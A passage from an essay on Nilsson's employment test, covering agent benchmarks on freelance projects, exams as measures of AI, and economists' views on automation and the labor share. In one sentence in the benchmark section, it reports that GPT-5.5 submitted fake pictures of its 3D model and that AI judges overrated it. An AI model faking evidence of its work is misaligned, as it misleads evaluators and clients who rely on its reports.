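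In the first results, from October 2025, the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By mid-June 2026 the record was 4.17%, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026). Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said there that AI agents could do parts of a project but rarely the whole, and that she did not expect quick improvement. Less than a month later the record was almost four times as high. The Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan's *AI打工大排行* (2026) reported 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

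The comparison was slightly uneven because Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. US export controls also interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, though it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the remaining projects. Part of the improvement came from a second AI agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

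The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI systems as judges, but these judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its model, and a judge had to open the model itself to discover that the pictures were fake.

A freelance project is still only part of a freelancer's job, which also includes finding clients, agreeing on prices and dealing with complaints. The projects are all remote, so like GDPval they don't cover the work of the dishwashers and roofer's helpers on Nilsson's list.

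Partial credit makes a large difference to results like these. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested AI on their own research group's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average, but this is the share of points they earned on a grading scheme, not the share of work that needed no further attention. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, 2026) described a UC Berkeley benchmark on which agents completed only about one in four tasks. The ten-step example shows how high and low scores can be compatible, because a machine that gets each step right 83% of the time finishes only about 16% of ten-step projects.

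Physical work needs a different kind of test. In *Building and Testing a General Intelligence Embodied in a Humanoid Robot* (2023), Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose of the robotics company Sanctuary AI proposed one called g+, meant to measure human-like intelligence in humanoid robots. They drew on Nilsson's employment test, so his influence here is documented. The company's recent work is much narrower. In June 2026 it was demonstrating one industrial task, plugging in wires for a car-parts supplier, according to The Robot Report's *Sanctuary AI validates physical AI performance at Tier 1 automotive supplier* (2026).

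### Exams written for people

Existing exams are attractive because real work is expensive to grade, and Muehlhauser had proposed using vocational ones to run Nilsson's test. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued that exams for people can mislead when given to machines, because they take ordinary human abilities for granted and test only what varies from person to person. A student who can say what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts surely also knows whether you can fold a watermelon, but a machine that answered the first question might fail the second.

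Davis was writing about systems of the GPT-3 era, and current models are unlikely to fail his watermelon example, but his argument doesn't depend on it. We can infer a person's other abilities from a good exam result only because we already know a lot about people. Davis also warned that machines can make rare but disastrous mistakes that no human would make, and a short exam is unlikely to reveal them.

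Truck driving, Muehlhauser's own example, shows that a system can do well on a written test without being able to do the job. GPT-3.5, which could only read and write text, scored 80% on the practice questions for the US commercial driver's license in *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing* (2023). Muehlhauser also required the driving exam, but many occupations have no equivalent. The US nursing license exam, for example, is written because candidates have already trained on patients, and GPT-3.5 scored 90% on practice questions for it.

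## Nilsson's 1984 argument and the economists

In 1984, Nilsson argued that the labor share, the fraction of total income that people earn by working, would fall toward zero, and that most people should welcome this if they had another source of income. Economists have since studied both claims in detail, though few mention Nilsson.

### The argument in five steps

Nilsson reasoned as follows:

1. AI will be able to do whatever people can do.
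2. Firms look for a way to replace any input that is costly. Nilsson called this the "law of reduction". Labor is costly, so firms will replace it once machines are cheaper.
3. A worker's income is an employer's cost. If labor is only a small part of the cost of everything an economy produces, wages can only be a small part of its income.
4. Demand is finite, so people won't buy enough extra goods to put everyone back to work.
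5. Too few jobs are beyond automation to carry an economy.

The last step is needed in addition to the first because customers sometimes want a person even when a machine could do the same thing. For example, few people would pay to watch two robots play tennis.

Suppose a product costs $100 to make, with $60 going to labor and $40 to everything else. Machines then take over 90% of the labor, or $54 worth, at a tenth of its cost:

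$40.00 (other costs) + $6.00 (remaining labor) + $5.40 (machines) = $51.40

Labor now accounts for $6 out of $51.40, or about 12%, down from 60%.

Finite demand mainly affects the number of jobs. Each unit now takes a tenth of the labor, so customers would have to buy ten times as many to keep all the workers busy. Even at $51.40 each, they would spend over five times as much on the product as before. Spending might rise that much for a new gadget, but it is very unlikely to for bread.

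Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a small labor market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside 300 people. With AI costing 70% as much as a human worker, it added 7.2 percentage points to unemployment when a 1% price cut raised a firm's sales by about 1.5%. It added only 0.3 points when the same cut raised sales by about 8%, because firms expanded and hired people as well as machines. AI raised unemployment more when it cost as much as people, since firms then had less reason to expand, a result that is surprising under the "law of reduction". Fofanah does not cite Nilsson, but the simulation supports his view that demand matters. Because it uses made-up parameters and fixed wages, it can't be used to estimate how many jobs are at risk.

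The fifth step matters most for the labor share. Suppose half of all spending goes to services that only people can provide, and that labor is their only cost. The overall labor share is then:

50% × 100% + 50% × 12% = 56%

That is close to the 60% the example started with, even though machines have taken over nearly all the work of making goods. If only 5% of spending went to such services, the labor share would be about 16%. So the first four steps can be right while people still earn most of their income by working. Spending on human services could also grow, because cheaper goods leave people with more money for concerts and massages.

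### Living without wages

Nilsson wanted governments to stop treating full employment as a goal. People would instead get their income from owning capital, such as shares in the companies that own the machines, or from government transfer payments.

Some letters in *AI's Impact on Employment* raised practical problems with this. Schopman argued that the owners of fully automated factories would leave for "better tax paradises" rather than pay for everyone else. Drager asked whether "a few shares of IBM stock" would make up for losing a skilled union job. They wouldn't, since replacing a $50,000 salary at a 4% return takes $1.25 million of stock. Christopher Dungan of the University of South Florida worried about the people who would still have to work while their former colleagues lived at leisure.

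Nilsson replied only that Schopman had suggested no solutions of his own. That is a weak answer, because Nilsson's transfers work only if a government can tax the owners. Schopman's objection is less of a problem for share ownership, as long as people get the shares before they lose their jobs. Schopman did agree with Nilsson that demand has limits, since people already "have more things than time to enjoy them".

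In his 2015 Pacific Standard essay, Nilsson was more pessimistic. He expected lasting unemployment, especially among people with little education, and didn't think anyone had found a good answer. He thought rebuilding roads and schools could provide work for a while, but that machines would eventually take those jobs too. His remedies were much the same as before: a negative income tax, larger entitlements, shorter workweeks, and stock ownership by all citizens. But he now doubted that an "outmoded 20th-century political system" could deliver them, and he feared unrest. He still thought many people would use their free time for study, crafts or volunteering, but he expected some to turn to drugs, theft or gangs.

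His view of the economics had changed less than his view of politics. He still expected automation to make the country "much richer".

### Comparative advantage

Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and Nobel Prize-winning economist, answered Nilsson with the principle of comparative advantage. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in what it does relatively best.

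Suppose a machine can make either 100 toys or 10 meals in an hour, and a person can make either one toy or one meal. The machine is faster at both, but each meal it cooks means 10 fewer toys, while each meal the person cooks means only one fewer. If the person cooks and trades each meal for five toys, both sides get more than they could by making everything themselves.

This shows that people could still find something useful to do, but not that they could live on the pay. If running the machine costs 10 cents an hour, it makes meals for a cent each, so nobody will pay a person more than a cent for an hour's cooking. Simon conceded that wages might fall below subsistence. His objection therefore leaves Nilsson's concern about income largely intact.

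Other leading economists were closer to Nilsson's view. Robert Solow, known for his theory of economic growth, agreed with him conditionally, and Wassily Leontief supported him.

The Foresight Institute's post on the "Nilsson Test" connects comparative advantage with the 2005 proposal. It quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who complained that technologists rely on amateur economics and economists on amateur forecasts of technology. Hanson thinks technologists find it plausible that machines will someday do almost all jobs for less than a human subsistence wage, while economists ignore the possibility. The post suggests building robots with minds unlike ours, so that their relative strengths would differ from ours and both sides would gain from trade.

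Different strengths would help only if they made some human work expensive for machines to copy. In the example, the person and the machine already have different relative strengths, and the pay is still a cent an hour. The suggestion also conflicts with Nilsson's aim of building machines that people could teach to do any job.

### Brynjolfsson and the case for helping workers

The main documented use of Nilsson's work by an economist is in Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), which treats Nilsson's goal as something to avoid. It quotes his claim about paid tasks from the 2005 article but does not cite the 1984 one. It also cites his distinction between "strong AI", which aims to match people, and "weak AI", which aims to help them. Brynjolfsson thought the grander name, "strong AI", had drawn many of the best researchers to automation. In 2015 Nilsson confirmed that he had concentrated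 on strong AI.

Brynjolfsson prefers augmentation, which means using technology to let people do things they couldn't do before. Workers can insist on a share of what they produce when a firm can't do without them, but they lose that power when a machine can replace them. The "trap" is a state in which most people have too little economic and political power to improve their position.

This is a serious objection to Nilsson's proposals, although Brynjolfsson did not discuss them. He accepted that a fully automated economy could, in principle, share its output widely, but people who weren't needed for production would depend on the decisions of those who controlled the machines. As a warning, he cited free trade, where economists had promised that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal. In his 1985 reply, Nilsson had only hoped that society could restrain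 "the self-serving uses of technology by the rich and powerful".

Brynjolfsson also argued that automation is less valuable than it seems. If ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had plenty of clay pots and a life of leisure, but no modern medicine. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. This weakens Nilsson's fourth step, because demand for things nobody has invented yet isn't finite in the way that demand for pots may be. But the argument doesn't show that people will make those things. Nilsson argued in 2015 that machines could do many of the new jobs as well.

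Brynjolfsson cited a 2018 study of 950 occupations, which he wrote with Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, to show how hard it is to automate a whole job. They found that machine learning could do some tasks in most of the occupations but could not do all the tasks in any of them, which is a score of zero on Nilsson's employment test. The study predates today's AI systems, so it is poor evidence about what they can do. A score of zero is also compatible with large job losses, as the example of ten jobs showed.

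In *The Turing Transformation* (2023), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb replied that automating one person's task can help another person. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the streets. Digital maps automated that skill and lowered taxi drivers' wages, but also let millions of people with ordinary driving skills compete for the work.

In their model, a job consists of two tasks, one of which requires a rare skill. AI takes over the skilled task, and anyone can do the other. In an example with numbers chosen to fit the model, one skilled worker earns as much as $100 a day before automation, and two unskilled workers earn $60 each working for themselves. After automation, all three can earn $84 each. The skilled worker loses $16, but total pay rises from $220 to $252.

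Agrawal and colleagues also noted that computers, which many people regard as a tool for helping workers, widened inequality because they helped the best-educated most. They concluded that a technology's effect on inequality depends on whose skills it replaces. This is a good reply to Brynjolfsson, who wanted engineers to aim for augmentation, but a weaker one to Nilsson, whom they do not cite. The gains depend on people keeping the second task, and a driverless taxi replaces both the driver's memory and the driving. The gains also depend on workers receiving the benefit, and Agrawal and colleagues left open whether the owners of AI would have enough market power to keep it.

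### Economic models of AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, comes closest to Nilsson's conclusion. He defines AGI as technology that allows computers to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend him for defining it in economic terms. Meeting this definition is much like getting a perfect score on Nilsson's employment test, but Restrepo does not cite Nilsson, so the similarity does not show influence.

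Restrepo explained why comparative advantage wouldn't keep the most important work for people. Suppose only people did some essential kind of work, such as producing energy. Computing power would keep growing while the number of people stayed the same, so this work would hold back the rest of the economy. Using computers for it would then become profitable too. Once computers do all essential work, a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

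The labor share can then be no higher than:

human work ÷ (computing power + human work)

If replacing all human work would take 100 units of computing power and the economy has another 100, labor's share of income is at most 50%. If the economy has another 9,900 instead, the share is at most 1%, even if workers earn as much as before.

Restrepo also argued that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they weren't, a representative group of workers could set up an economy without AGI and earn their old wages there. Individual workers could still suffer large losses, especially if machines suddenly became able to do their jobs. The argument also depends on nothing else being scarce, because workers who left would need land and energy that the AGI economy might use. Restrepo replied that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, but that doesn't help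 people who own no land.

In this model the labor share falls toward zero even if some jobs are done only by people, so Nilsson's fifth step seems unnecessary. But Restrepo assumed that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a "human touch". He imagined an AI therapist that knows you perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. Such a therapist may satisfy someone who wants treatment, but not someone who wants another person's company. If people spend a large part of their income on services they value for human company, the labor share can stay high, as in the 56% example.

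Restrepo suggested either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. These are close to Nilsson's ideas of transfers and capital ownership.

Other models are less definite. Korinek and Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be and machines eventually do them all. But if automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. Wages could also fall well before full automation if machines took over tasks faster than the economy built up capital. Their abstract does not mention Nilsson.

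In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks for people and about 60% if new tasks fully offset the lost ones. The idea of new tasks comes from Restrepo and Daron Acemoglu, whom the paper credits, rather than from Nilsson. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) concludes, also without reference to Nilsson, that labor income can survive even as the automated share of tasks approaches 100%, if technology or additional capital makes the remaining human work productive enough.

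Wages can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If total income rises from $100 to $150 while labor's share drops from 60% to 50%, workers' income rises from $60 to $75. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimated that the falling labor share accounted for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019, and concluded that further automation should raise wages in all twelve of the industrialized countries they studied. Their abstract does not mention Nilsson, but the result matters for his argument because he moves quickly from labor's share of income to the need for another source of income. If labor's share fell from 60% to 12%, total income would have to grow fivefold for workers to earn as much as before.

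In the most extreme scenario for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, the US labor share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten those other jobs too. The paper's review of earlier research does not name Nilsson.

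Korinek and colleagues found that AI's effects on the labor market have so far been "relatively muted", even though its use has grown quickly. Evidence on starting wages in the most exposed occupations is mixed. The effects may stay small, or they may have barely begun. Their scenarios hardly differ until after 2027, so current employment figures can't show which is the case.
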